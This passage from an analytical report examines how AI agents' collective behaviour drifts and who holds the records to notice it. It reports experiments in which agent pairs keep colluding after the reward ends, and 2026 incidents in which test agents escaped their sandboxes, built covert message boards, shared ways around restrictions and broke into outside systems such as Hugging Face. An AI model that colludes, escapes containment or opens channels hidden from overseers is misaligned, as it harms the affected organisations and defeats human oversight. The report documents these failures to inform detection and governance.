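Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed it under different conditions. The experiment used 45 histories, 15 from each of three models (GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), and 1,325 runs. After being told that the reward had ended, pairs still colluded in 56 per cent of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 100 per cent with DeepSeek and 97 per cent with Gemini. Wiping both agents' memories brought the rate to zero in every case.

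Replacing one agent with a fresh copy of the same model had a mixed effect. Without a reward, the new agent never accepted unverified work, but its experienced partner still did so in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the new agent often learned to accept unverified work too. Among Gemini pairs, collusion returned within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 runs in which two fresh agents began colluding that quickly.

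This is a serious problem for ordinary testing, because developers typically test fresh copies. Here the experienced copy broke a rule that the fresh copy followed, although both ran the same model. They differed in their stored history, which a deployer may hold and the model's developer may never examine as a whole.

"Collusion" is a strong word for what the agents did, because nobody could follow the rule they ignored and still do the job. When Cahyono let complete logs through the channel and planted faulty work, the experienced agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Although they were used to accepting summaries, they were still careful when they could see the evidence.

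### What anyone could see on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had his own agent build it. More than 2.8 million agents had signed up by late February, according to *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent* (De Mooy, 2026). Meta acquired the site in March, according to a Reuters report that *Form Without Function* (2026) cites. Flint and colleagues still described activity there in the present tense in September. The measurements below come from the site's first weeks, before the sale.

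Moltbook's operator held the posts, comments and votes, as well as the access keys and the accounts behind them. Outsiders learned about those accounts when researchers at the security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected. It showed that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents registered at the time, an average of 88 each. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts this finding and adds that one owner could control hundreds of agents and that no mechanism existed to detect this. Even Moltbook's operator may not have known who owned every agent, since *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes linking an agent to a human operator as optional.

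Neither the operator nor outside researchers could tell from a post which model had written it, or whether a model had written it. Anyone with an agent's access key could post as that agent, and for a time the exposed database let people post as any agent. The model developer's logs might contain the prompt behind a post, unless the model was self-hosted.

Li tried to estimate human involvement from the timing of agents' posts. Many agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent at intervals of four hours or more to read the forum and perhaps post. Regular gaps between posts therefore suggest an agent following its schedule, and irregular gaps suggest a person intervening. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's gaps by their average, and classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five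 posts, 15.3 per cent fell in the autonomous group and 54.8 per cent in the human-influenced group.

These estimates measure regularity more than authorship. An autonomous agent looks irregular if its owner switches off the laptop at night, and a scheduled script can publish human writing at perfect intervals. Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown around the start of February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Agents with irregular timing came back first, as the method predicts, but attentive owners would reconnect early regardless of who wrote their agents' posts. A classification based on promotional language and similar signs in the text was not significantly related to the timing groups.

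Researchers also disagree about whether the agents changed one another. De Mooy cites an analysis by Jing Wang that found "profound individual inertia": the agents' behaviour depended on their initial prompts and models and hardly at all on social feedback. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced them. Both findings could be true if agents respond to votes and local templates but rarely to individual replies. Owners could also have produced the convergence by rewriting their agents' instructions after seeing which posts did well. Researchers cannot tell from the public posts which of these happened.

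### How far the experiments carry over

There are good reasons to doubt that these findings apply to agents at work. In the naming game, agents only have to match each other, and they lose points for every failure. A procurement agent has a budget, instructions and an owner who may object to the result. Cahyono also tried two market settings but could not use either, because fresh agents did not compete in them, so persistent collusion would have looked the same as their ordinary conduct. Moltbook, the only large population here outside a laboratory, provides little evidence of spontaneous group behaviour. Li traced six widely reported phenomena there, including a religion and claims of consciousness, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

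But a group effect is possible even when humans direct the agents. The committed agents in the naming game follow a fixed script, and a person with many accounts could play the same role. On Moltbook, four accounts at one point produced 32 per cent of all comments, until the operator intervened and their share fell to 0.5 per cent. The 32 per cent share is above many of the thresholds in the experiments. However, those thresholds are for agents that meet at random and must respond to one another. Most posts on Moltbook received no response, so the four accounts' comments may have changed very little.

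Memory may explain part of the gap between the laboratory and Moltbook. Cahyono's pairs stopped colluding when they lost their histories, and naming-game agents choose their letters from a record of past rounds. De Mooy argues that Moltbook's agents lacked the lasting, shared memory that coordination needs, but expects this to change as companies build products on OpenClaw, whose creator joined OpenAI in February 2026. Nobody has yet tested this forecast on a population of deployed agents. Flint and colleagues also cite a case outside such games, in which agents that were supposed to run in isolation found a shared channel and developed conventions within hours.

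I think the experiments show, across several models and more than one kind of task, that single-agent tests can miss a change in group behaviour. They don't measure how often this happens in commerce.

### Noticing a change and judging its harm

Coordination on prices can do harm, unlike coordination on whether to say Q or M, but in laboratory tests its effect depends heavily on the number and type of agents in the market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that patient agents raised prices by 22 per cent when there were two of them and 36 per cent when there were three, but by only 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Adding a simpler kind of pricing algorithm prevented sustained coordination. A monitor that finds agents' prices moving together therefore has reason to investigate, but the harm may be anywhere from large to negligible.

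High prices alone do not prove collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that collusion depends on how agents would react to one another, for example by punishing a rival that cuts its price. Agents that misread their market can also keep prices high, but that problem needs a different remedy. A marketplace's operator can see the prices, but somebody has to test the agents' reactions to distinguish the two cases. A later section discusses how to detect a slow price change in a real market, German petrol.

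The records needed for each task also differ. A platform operator could notice a new convention in the naming game from messages alone, by counting letters. Finding that memory sustained the collusion in Cahyono's experiment required deleting parts of both agents' histories and observing the effect. On Moltbook, researchers could measure changes in millions of public posts, but to learn whether agents or their owners were responsible, they would have needed the owners' instructions, which the owners and the developers held.

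## Who knew what in the agent incidents of 2026

The researchers who ran the experiments had every agent's records and knew which agents were theirs. In 2026, AI agents entered several organisations' computer systems without permission, and the companies running the agents had to work out afterwards that the agents were theirs. This took nine days in the fastest case and at least six months in the slowest.

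### An intruder of unknown origin

From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing internally for hacking skill broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers publish AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for material that would help them pass the test. They had got past the limits on their test environment by exploiting software flaws and using access credentials that other people had left exposed online.

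Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous agent system, describes a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and states that the company did not know which model the agents used. Hugging Face had by then reported the incident to law enforcement agencies, so they also knew the victim and the method but had no suspect.

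Some model companies may have received part of the evidence without knowing it. Hugging Face's analysts first sent the attack log to commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked it because it looked like a hacking attempt. The analysts then switched to a downloaded model on their own machines. Hugging Face did not name the providers, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was among them.

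On 17 July OpenAI did get in touch, but as a customer. It wanted to know whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

| Date (2026) | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Other affected firms | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | – | One team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet | – | – |
| 27 June | – | Responders trace an alert to the hacking test and let the test continue | – | – |
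| 5–6 July | – | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal server, and rebuild it | JFrog, which makes the server's software, learns of a flaw in it | – |
| 13–16 July | Detects the intrusion; knows that AI agents did it, but not whose | – | – | Law enforcement agencies receive Hugging Face's report |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI as a customer | Knows of the intrusion; asks about its own data | – | – |
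| 19 July | – | Receives an alert about its own systems; sees no link to Hugging Face | – | – |
| 20 July | Learns that the agents were probably OpenAI's | Finds that its evidence matches Hugging Face's | – | – |
| 21 July | – | Names its models publicly | Can read the public statement | Can read the public statement |
| 28 July | – | Has found that agents used four accounts on four other services | OpenAI is notifying the services' owners | – |
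| 26 August | – | Publishes its chronology, including the earlier warnings | Can read the chronology | Can read the chronology |

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes contacts with Hugging Face, JFrog and other companies. It does not mention OpenAI notifying any authority, so it is unclear whether the company did so before its public statement.

### What joined the records

The alert of 19 July concerned agents in a later test run that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, not Hugging Face, six days after the intrusion had ended. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found an account on an outside storage service where agents had been leaving files, some of which contained Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July the staff wrote to Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials.

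Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered its own role.

The two companies made the connection by comparing credentials, an account name and a server name. Neither had to hand over its logs or analyse how the agents behaved. If Hugging Face had found the server name by 17 July, the companies could have made the match that day, when they were in contact. But OpenAI was asking as a possible victim, and nobody had a reason to check whether it was the source.

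When OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement on 21 July, it wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the attack on its own systems, but OpenAI did not notice the intrusion into Hugging Face while it was happening. Without the later attack, there might have been no alert to follow up.

### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

OpenAI had far more of the record than Hugging Face, and had it much earlier. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on an internal server, asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.

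On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders connected it to the hacking test and to the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had brought the server down, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate that the message board existed or why it mattered, although the responders of 27 June knew about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

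METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. All those messages had passed through OpenAI's server before the company asked Hugging Face about its customer data.

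These counts are approximate because the reviewers lacked data on a small part of the activity and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they say these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period the review covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. The review did not examine the events of May or OpenAI's response to the alerts, so the history of missed warnings comes from OpenAI's own account. That account is somewhat easier to believe because it is unflattering to the company.

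The public learned about the collective side of the attack even later. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first disclosed the message board in a conference talk on 5 August, 15 days after naming its models as the intruders.

OpenAI now claims that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this assessment in hindsight, on a case it already understood, but the result suggests that the data it held in July were sufficient. It needed both a person or program to read the data and the authority to stop the test.

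### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to learn what its agent had done and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. Better records might have shortened the first delay. A portal's access log normally shows an address and perhaps an account, so OpenAI was much better placed than the portal to recognise whose agent it was.

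The second part is OpenAI's delay in passing on a fact it already had. The company may have needed some of that time to check its finding. Combining logs would not have shortened the delay, but a deadline might have. A later section covers the laws that set one.

### One contractor, several developers

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing transcripts of 141,006 test runs on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April. The models were instructed to break into fictional companies and told they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet.

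Anthropic told its testing partner and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. So for as long as three months or more, the transcripts were the only record that anyone was likely to recognise as an attack by Claude, and nobody had read them closely enough to notice.

The first search also missed an incident from January. Anthropic found it in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, in a set that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review more closely, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic could do this only because it had kept test transcripts for at least six months. The January transcript would have been deleted by March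 under the 30-day limit that ordinarily applies to customers' data.

Anthropic's post of 30 July named its partner as Irregular, a security-testing company. Anthropic's later assessment states that a single partner built all four tests, so the January incident also occurred in an Irregular test. Meta disclosed an incident in the first week of August and named Irregular. According to ComplexDiscovery, OpenAI reported an incident in an Irregular test on 4 August, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted that Irregular's website also listed Google as a customer. Google has since made a similar disclosure and named Irregular.

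| Incident | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | Delay | When the developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days from the start | 20 July |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 44–74 days | 10 September |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 24 July | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest | From 27 July |
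| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | 6 to 8 months | By September |

The delay was shortest in the one case where the victim noticed the intrusion and published what it knew. Six incidents are too few to establish a rule, but the obvious explanation is that OpenAI could look for activity matching Hugging Face's evidence, while Anthropic had to search without knowing whether there was anything to find.

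### Who could have seen the common factor first

Irregular was best placed to see that several developers had the same problem, because it ran the test environments for all of them. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in mid-August, explains that one test scenario was involved in several customers' cases. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name for the scenario without realising that a real website used it. A few models from different developers strayed from the simulated target and attacked the real site.

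Anthropic could see that four of its runs had attacked the same organisation, but not that a competitor's models had also attacked it. Irregular could in principle have noticed the overlap as soon as a second customer's model reached that site. The site's owner might also have noticed repeated break-ins, but would have struggled to tell that competing developers' models were responsible.

Irregular says it did not notice the incidents because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because the tests consist of hacking, which fills their logs with activity that any ordinary security monitor would flag. A much simpler check for traffic to addresses outside the simulation would have avoided the second problem, since such traffic was worth examining regardless of what the model was doing.

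After Anthropic contacted Irregular on 27 July, the contractor could compare its customers' runs. The public could not connect the incidents until at least two developers had named Irregular, about a week later. By 7 August, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) was reporting on three developers together, and on 10 August, OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) grouped them in a public incident monitor. The monitor could group them because the developers had named the same company in their statements. The link would have been harder to find if Anthropic had written only "a testing partner".

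Irregular says it waited to publish its post until its customers had commented publicly, out of respect for their own processes. The Record reported that Irregular would not say how many incidents there had been in total. A contractor that works for rival developers has the widest view of their shared problems, but also good commercial reasons to keep each customer's affairs private. Irregular now wants companies to agree in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident, one of several calls for joint safety work that followed.

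Irregular, the contractor, traces the later disclosures to a single scenario and calls them the same underlying issue. But Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios that shared an open internet connection. That connection let the models reach real sites, and the invented name led different developers' models to attack the same one. An investigator who had only Irregular's summary might fix the name and overlook the open connection.

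Incidents can also seem to have more in common than they do. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In OpenAI's internal test, by contrast, agents had exploited software flaws to get out. A tally of models that went beyond their tests would group these cases with Irregular's, although the causes were different. Anthropic's post also acknowledges that the company's monitoring had neglected outside tests above all, and sets conditions for its partners, such as continuous monitoring and a network check before each test.

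### Sudden intrusions and slow change

Each of these events was an incident rather than a gradual drift, and the agents in each case belonged to one developer. A sceptic could therefore accept everything above and conclude only that companies are slow to recognise their own agents' work. That is a problem of attribution, and it tells us little about gradual changes across a whole market.

The contractor's tests don't show drift. The same fault was present each time, and Anthropic found that each of its runs involved a single agent working alone. The Medicare case doesn't show drift either, because it involved a single agent on a single day. The contractor's tests do show how a common cause can stay hidden when each company sees only its own few examples of it.

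The behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion developed over two months. An agent left the first note on 12 May, agents were holding two-way exchanges on a second server by 17 June, and by 26 June they were sharing ways to get around restrictions. OpenAI later reviewed one training run and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents, such as passing on data, had risen sharply. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, so counting only the total would not have revealed the increase.

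OpenAI also tried to remove the pattern by rebuilding the server on 5 and 6 July. This deleted the old message board, but by 8 July agents had started a new one using a different method. OpenAI notes that these agents came from a model it had trained while the earlier board was in use, and believes the training reinforced the habit of improvising such channels. In Cahyono's experiment, wiping the agents' memories ended their collusion. If OpenAI's explanation is right, wiping the board could not have the same effect, because the habit was already part of the model. This was not entrenchment, since nobody depended on the message board and OpenAI was able to stop all use of the model on 25 July.

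In at least one case outside a designed experiment, the joint behaviour of many agents changed gradually and the people in charge did not recognise it. The case is weak support for the claim that divided records cause such failures, because OpenAI owned all of the agents and could have read every message. Some of its staff had information that did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response. In June, when responders had found the message board, the staff on call let the test run. Pooling logs across companies would not have corrected that judgement, and people running a pool with the same priorities could repeat it on a larger scale.

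Agents from different developers did not influence one another in any of these cases. The agents that broke into Hugging Face all ran on OpenAI's models, and the models in Irregular's tests attacked the same website independently. The claim that drift can arise between different companies' agents without any of the companies noticing is still based on the experiments and on reasoning about who holds which records.

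The lack of such a case is less reassuring given how OpenAI found its trend. Its staff went back through millions of training and test records because agents had broken into another company and that company had noticed. A gradual change in prices or contract terms would give nobody a similar reason to look.

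## Threat sharing among AI developers through the Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, four of the developers in the 2026 incidents, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit whose members also include Amazon and Microsoft. In March 2025, the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share data on risks specific to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

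### What the agreement covers

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks, which get a model past its safeguards, and poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share suspected culprits, methods of attack and technical signs of an attack.
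- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

The Forum has published little about how information gets from one company to another. Its announcement describes early briefings based on material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its reports on malicious users, the Forum helped notify researchers in the same field at other member companies. Neither the announcement nor the Forum's later papers explain how a company submits information, how soon the others receive it, or whether they learn who sent it.

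The confidentiality terms are also known only in outline. Only members may receive information, and the Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security, including threat detection, model testing and repairs to a company's own systems. Under these terms, a company that learned of a rival's flaw could not use it in a sales pitch, but the Forum does not explain how it would detect such misuse.

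### What members have shared

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported on the first year of its members' information-sharing agreement. Members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and computer security.

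The update contains no numbers and does not state how many items members shared, whether all six contributed, how quickly anyone acted or which flaws they fixed. The Forum's paper of May 2026 credits the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements" but does not describe any. An outsider can conclude that the channel works, but cannot tell how many items it carries each year.

The May paper is more useful for its distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and is meant to prevent harm. Incident reporting begins with a specific event and runs one way, usually to a public authority and usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it.

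In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's warning to Hugging Face on 20 July was incident response, and Hugging Face's report to law enforcement was close to incident reporting. In May, OpenAI had discovered that its agents were leaving one another messages. That discovery could have been a subject for information sharing, because the Frontier Model Forum considers voluntary channels better suited to near misses and early signs of trouble. The Forum warns that companies will share less if joining a sharing scheme can trigger a legal duty to report.

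The agreement could not have helped much with the faulty tests that Irregular ran for several members, because the developers did not know they had anything to share until they searched their own records.

### The cooperation against model copying

Members have a stronger reason to share when an outsider is harming all of them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, which is much cheaper than building an equally capable model from scratch. It is adversarial when done without permission from the teacher's owner. In February 2026, Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities in this way.

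OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, so most of the account depends on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

The report does not list the data the companies shared. It says they aimed to detect copying, identify who is responsible and stop them, and it compares their cooperation to the way cybersecurity firms exchange information about attackers and their tactics. Account details, network addresses and the timing and volume of requests would serve those aims, so the companies may have shared data of that kind, though this is an inference from their aims. They could have done so without showing each other ordinary customers' conversations.

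The companies had a clear commercial motive to share information. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in lost profit. Each company was a victim and was sharing information about someone else's misconduct. Even so, cooperation was limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. Two months later, the Forum's executive director was still asking for clearer guidance, particularly on distillation, in testimony to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

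Developers face no common enemy when the problem is slow drift. If sellers' agents gradually push up prices, the developer of their model has satisfied customers, and disclosing this would mean reporting on its own product.

### Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse

The US government has set up a channel for sharing information with a public body. On 14 July 2026, the day after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. President Trump had ordered it in June because AI models were finding flaws faster than people could fix them. The Treasury houses the clearinghouse, with support from the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

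Gold Eagle receives reports of software flaws, mainly those that AI has found. Its staff check that each flaw is real and remove duplicates (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Reports that meet CISA's requirements then become cases in VINCE, the agency's existing system for coordinating disclosure. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws matter most and work on repairs, but the programme cannot order a company to fix anything. It also tries to stop several teams from scanning the same software.

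According to Cybersecurity Dive, anyone may report a flaw to the government's vulnerability clearinghouse, and the government had not named the participating companies at the launch. Anthropic has said it will take part. Private programmes already do similar work, including one run by the Linux Foundation with support from Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts called the government's promises overblown, though the clearinghouse could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first.

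*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that companies should keep reporting active incidents through existing channels rather than through Gold Eagle. The flaw in JFrog's software that OpenAI's agents exploited would therefore suit Gold Eagle, but the agents' break-in at Hugging Face would not. A change in how agents bargain would not suit it either, because such a change involves no faulty software.

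### Why a company would withhold its logs

These channels mostly carry information about attackers or other people's software. Finding drift would require information about a company's own agents and customers, to which the competitive objection fully applies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes intense commercial pressure on developers and adds that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even beneficial cooperation.

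Interaction logs show a developer's customers, volumes and weaknesses. A rival that read the log of the hardware purchase would learn who the buyer was and how much it could spend. It could learn from many logs which customers were growing and which tasks the model did badly, and then approach those customers with an offer.

Volumes may be harder to keep secret than companies expect. In the invented market, B's agents take part in interactions 500,000 times a month. If every log carried a counterparty label, B would see that 25 per cent of its agents' partners were its own agents and 40 per cent were A's. If agents meet at random, B could then calculate that A's agents take part about 800,000 times (500,000 × 40 / 25), without any data from A. Refusing joint counts would therefore do little to protect volumes once labels exist, so a developer that wants to keep its volumes secret has good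 reason to oppose the labels.

Submitting reports anonymously protects a company less when the group is small. If one of six members sends an unsigned report, each recipient has only five possible senders to consider, and the details of the flaw may identify the model. Anonymity can also remove facts that investigators need. OpenAI and Hugging Face, for example, matched their records using an account name and the name of an OpenAI server. Anonymity works better for reports of flaws in widely used software, which any of thousands of people could have sent.

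A neutral recipient could keep the raw records from rivals and return only the combined result. The Forum already has staff, legal agreements and a secure channel, but it depends on its members for support, and its present job is to pass information between them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to open a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it would be modeled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American brokers. Such a body might be independent of any single developer, but smaller competitors could still doubt its independence from its founders.

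Companies have reasons to worry about sharing data with a government, even though it has no products to sell. Meserole asked Congress to clarify when agencies might have to disclose what companies give them voluntarily. Agencies can also lose data. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that an intruder reached part of the systems at the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, which then took some of them offline. The Treasury also houses Gold Eagle, which would hold details of unrepaired flaws. Whoever the recipient is, several developers' logs stored together would be a more valuable target than any one company's. A later section explains methods that would reduce this risk by computing joint totals without collecting the logs.

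### Who pays for a report

A company that reports its own faults bears the cost, while every Forum member benefits. Suppose a report is worth $1 million to each of the six members, including the company that makes it, and costs that company $3 million in lost customers and legal trouble. The group would gain a net $3 million, but the reporting company would lose a net $2 million, so it probably won't report the fault.

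The incentives to share are different for model copying. A company that exposes a copier risks little embarrassment, and it needs other companies' evidence to see the copier's full activity. Jailbreaks are an intermediate case. Sharing one reveals a weakness in the sender's model, but the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so the sender may not look worse than its rivals.

The decision could change if only members that contribute reports received those of other members. If the other five members each make one report a year of the same value, access is worth $5 million a year to the company. It would then accept a $2 million loss on its own report to keep that access. The Forum's papers describe sharing as reciprocal but do not mention such a rule.

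The reciprocity rule would be hard to enforce because the other members must notice that a company is withholding something, and the evidence is usually in that company's own records. In May, for example, only OpenAI knew about its agents' message board. A member could also keep its access by sharing minor findings and withholding serious ones. Reciprocity therefore works best for facts that several members can observe independently, as when a copier uses accounts at more than one company.

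### Developers outside the group

The Forum's six members do not include smaller developers. In February the Forum planned to try sharing threat information with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on this. Until it does, an outside company may learn of a jailbreak later than its larger competitors, which makes its product worse and its customers less safe.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to include. Most Chinese models are open-weight, according to Bloomberg's report, and the three Chinese developers that Anthropic accused are among the companies the members are trying to stop. The members are unlikely to invite these companies into a channel that exists partly to catch them. Even if open-weight developers joined, the logs of self-hosted agents would be missing, so a pool of developers in the invented market would still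 hold both sides of only 64 per cent of interactions.

Reciprocal access does not help a developer that has no logs to offer. A recipient could instead accept records from deployers and platform operators. Gold Eagle is closer to this than the Forum is because it accepts reports from anyone, though only about software flaws.

### Would slow drift appear?

The information that members share under the Forum's present scope would reveal very little about gradual change in ordinary interactions. In the example where prices rise 1 per cent a week, members have no attacker to report as a threat, and the agents are following their instructions, which takes no dangerous ability. A member might stretch the vulnerability category to include the price rise, since that category covers flaws in a model's "intended functionality", but the member would first have to know that something was wrong.

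Forum members share findings, but detecting drift requires comparing routine records. Meserole recommended that channels prioritise "signal rather than volume" so that important warnings do not get lost. This works for jailbreaks, where one good example is enough, but not for the worked example, where A needed 431,000 interactions with B's agents in each period to detect the drift and no single interaction would have seemed worth sending.

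The agreement could still help after a member had noticed a change. If A found more harmful outcomes in its dealings with B's agents, it could ask B through a trusted channel to check its records. B might then find the cause in its agents' reasoning. The agreement would cover this exchange only if the problem counted as a safety or security matter, and a slow rise in prices might not.

To look for drift directly, members would need to add a fourth category, such as monthly counts of outcomes for each pair of developers. The Forum believes its narrow scope makes the information useful and keeps companies willing to take part, which is an argument against any broad expansion. Sharing a few agreed counts would be a smaller step than pooling conversations, but members would still have to report regularly on their own agents, even in months when nobody had attacked them and nothing had visibly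 gone wrong.

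## The 2026 dispute over an antitrust exemption for AI safety cooperation

Uncertainty about antitrust law had already limited the Forum members' cooperation against model copying. It became a matter of public dispute after the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. Developers wanted legal room to cooperate on safety, and enforcers suspected some of them of wanting protection from competition. The law treats telling a rival about a risk very differently from agreeing with a rival to slow down, but the two were often conflated in the dispute. Noticing drift requires only the first kind of cooperation, sharing information.

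### How US law judges an exchange between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", which courts take to mean unreasonable restraints. The law firm Holland & Knight describes two ways of deciding what is unreasonable. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without examining their effects. The main examples are price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up a market and agreeing to restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

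Courts normally judge an exchange of information with no further agreement under the rule of reason, so the result depends on what the companies exchange and on their market. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. The Supreme Court found a violation, although the companies had not agreed on a price. In the *Maple Flooring* case (1925), it had allowed a trade association to circulate average costs and summaries of past sales.

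In their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which both enforce these laws, listed the main factors that make sharing data a concern. They worried more about data on prices, output, costs or strategic plans than about other data, more about current figures and future plans than about old figures, and more about one company's numbers than about totals that conceal each company's share.

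The agencies once had a policy of ordinarily not challenging health-care providers' surveys of prices or wages if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed to each statistic, with none supplying more than 25 per cent of the data. The agencies withdrew this policy in 2023, but it remains a useful yardstick. The pool of developers A, B and C in the invented market would not meet it, because the pool has only three members and A supplies half of its agents (40 of 80). Falling outside the policy did not make an exchange illegal, but it left the companies with no assurance that the agencies would leave it alone.

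The government, customers and competitors can all sue under antitrust law, and a private plaintiff who wins recovers three times its loss. An agency's promise not to prosecute therefore removes only part of the risk.

### The assurances that companies still have

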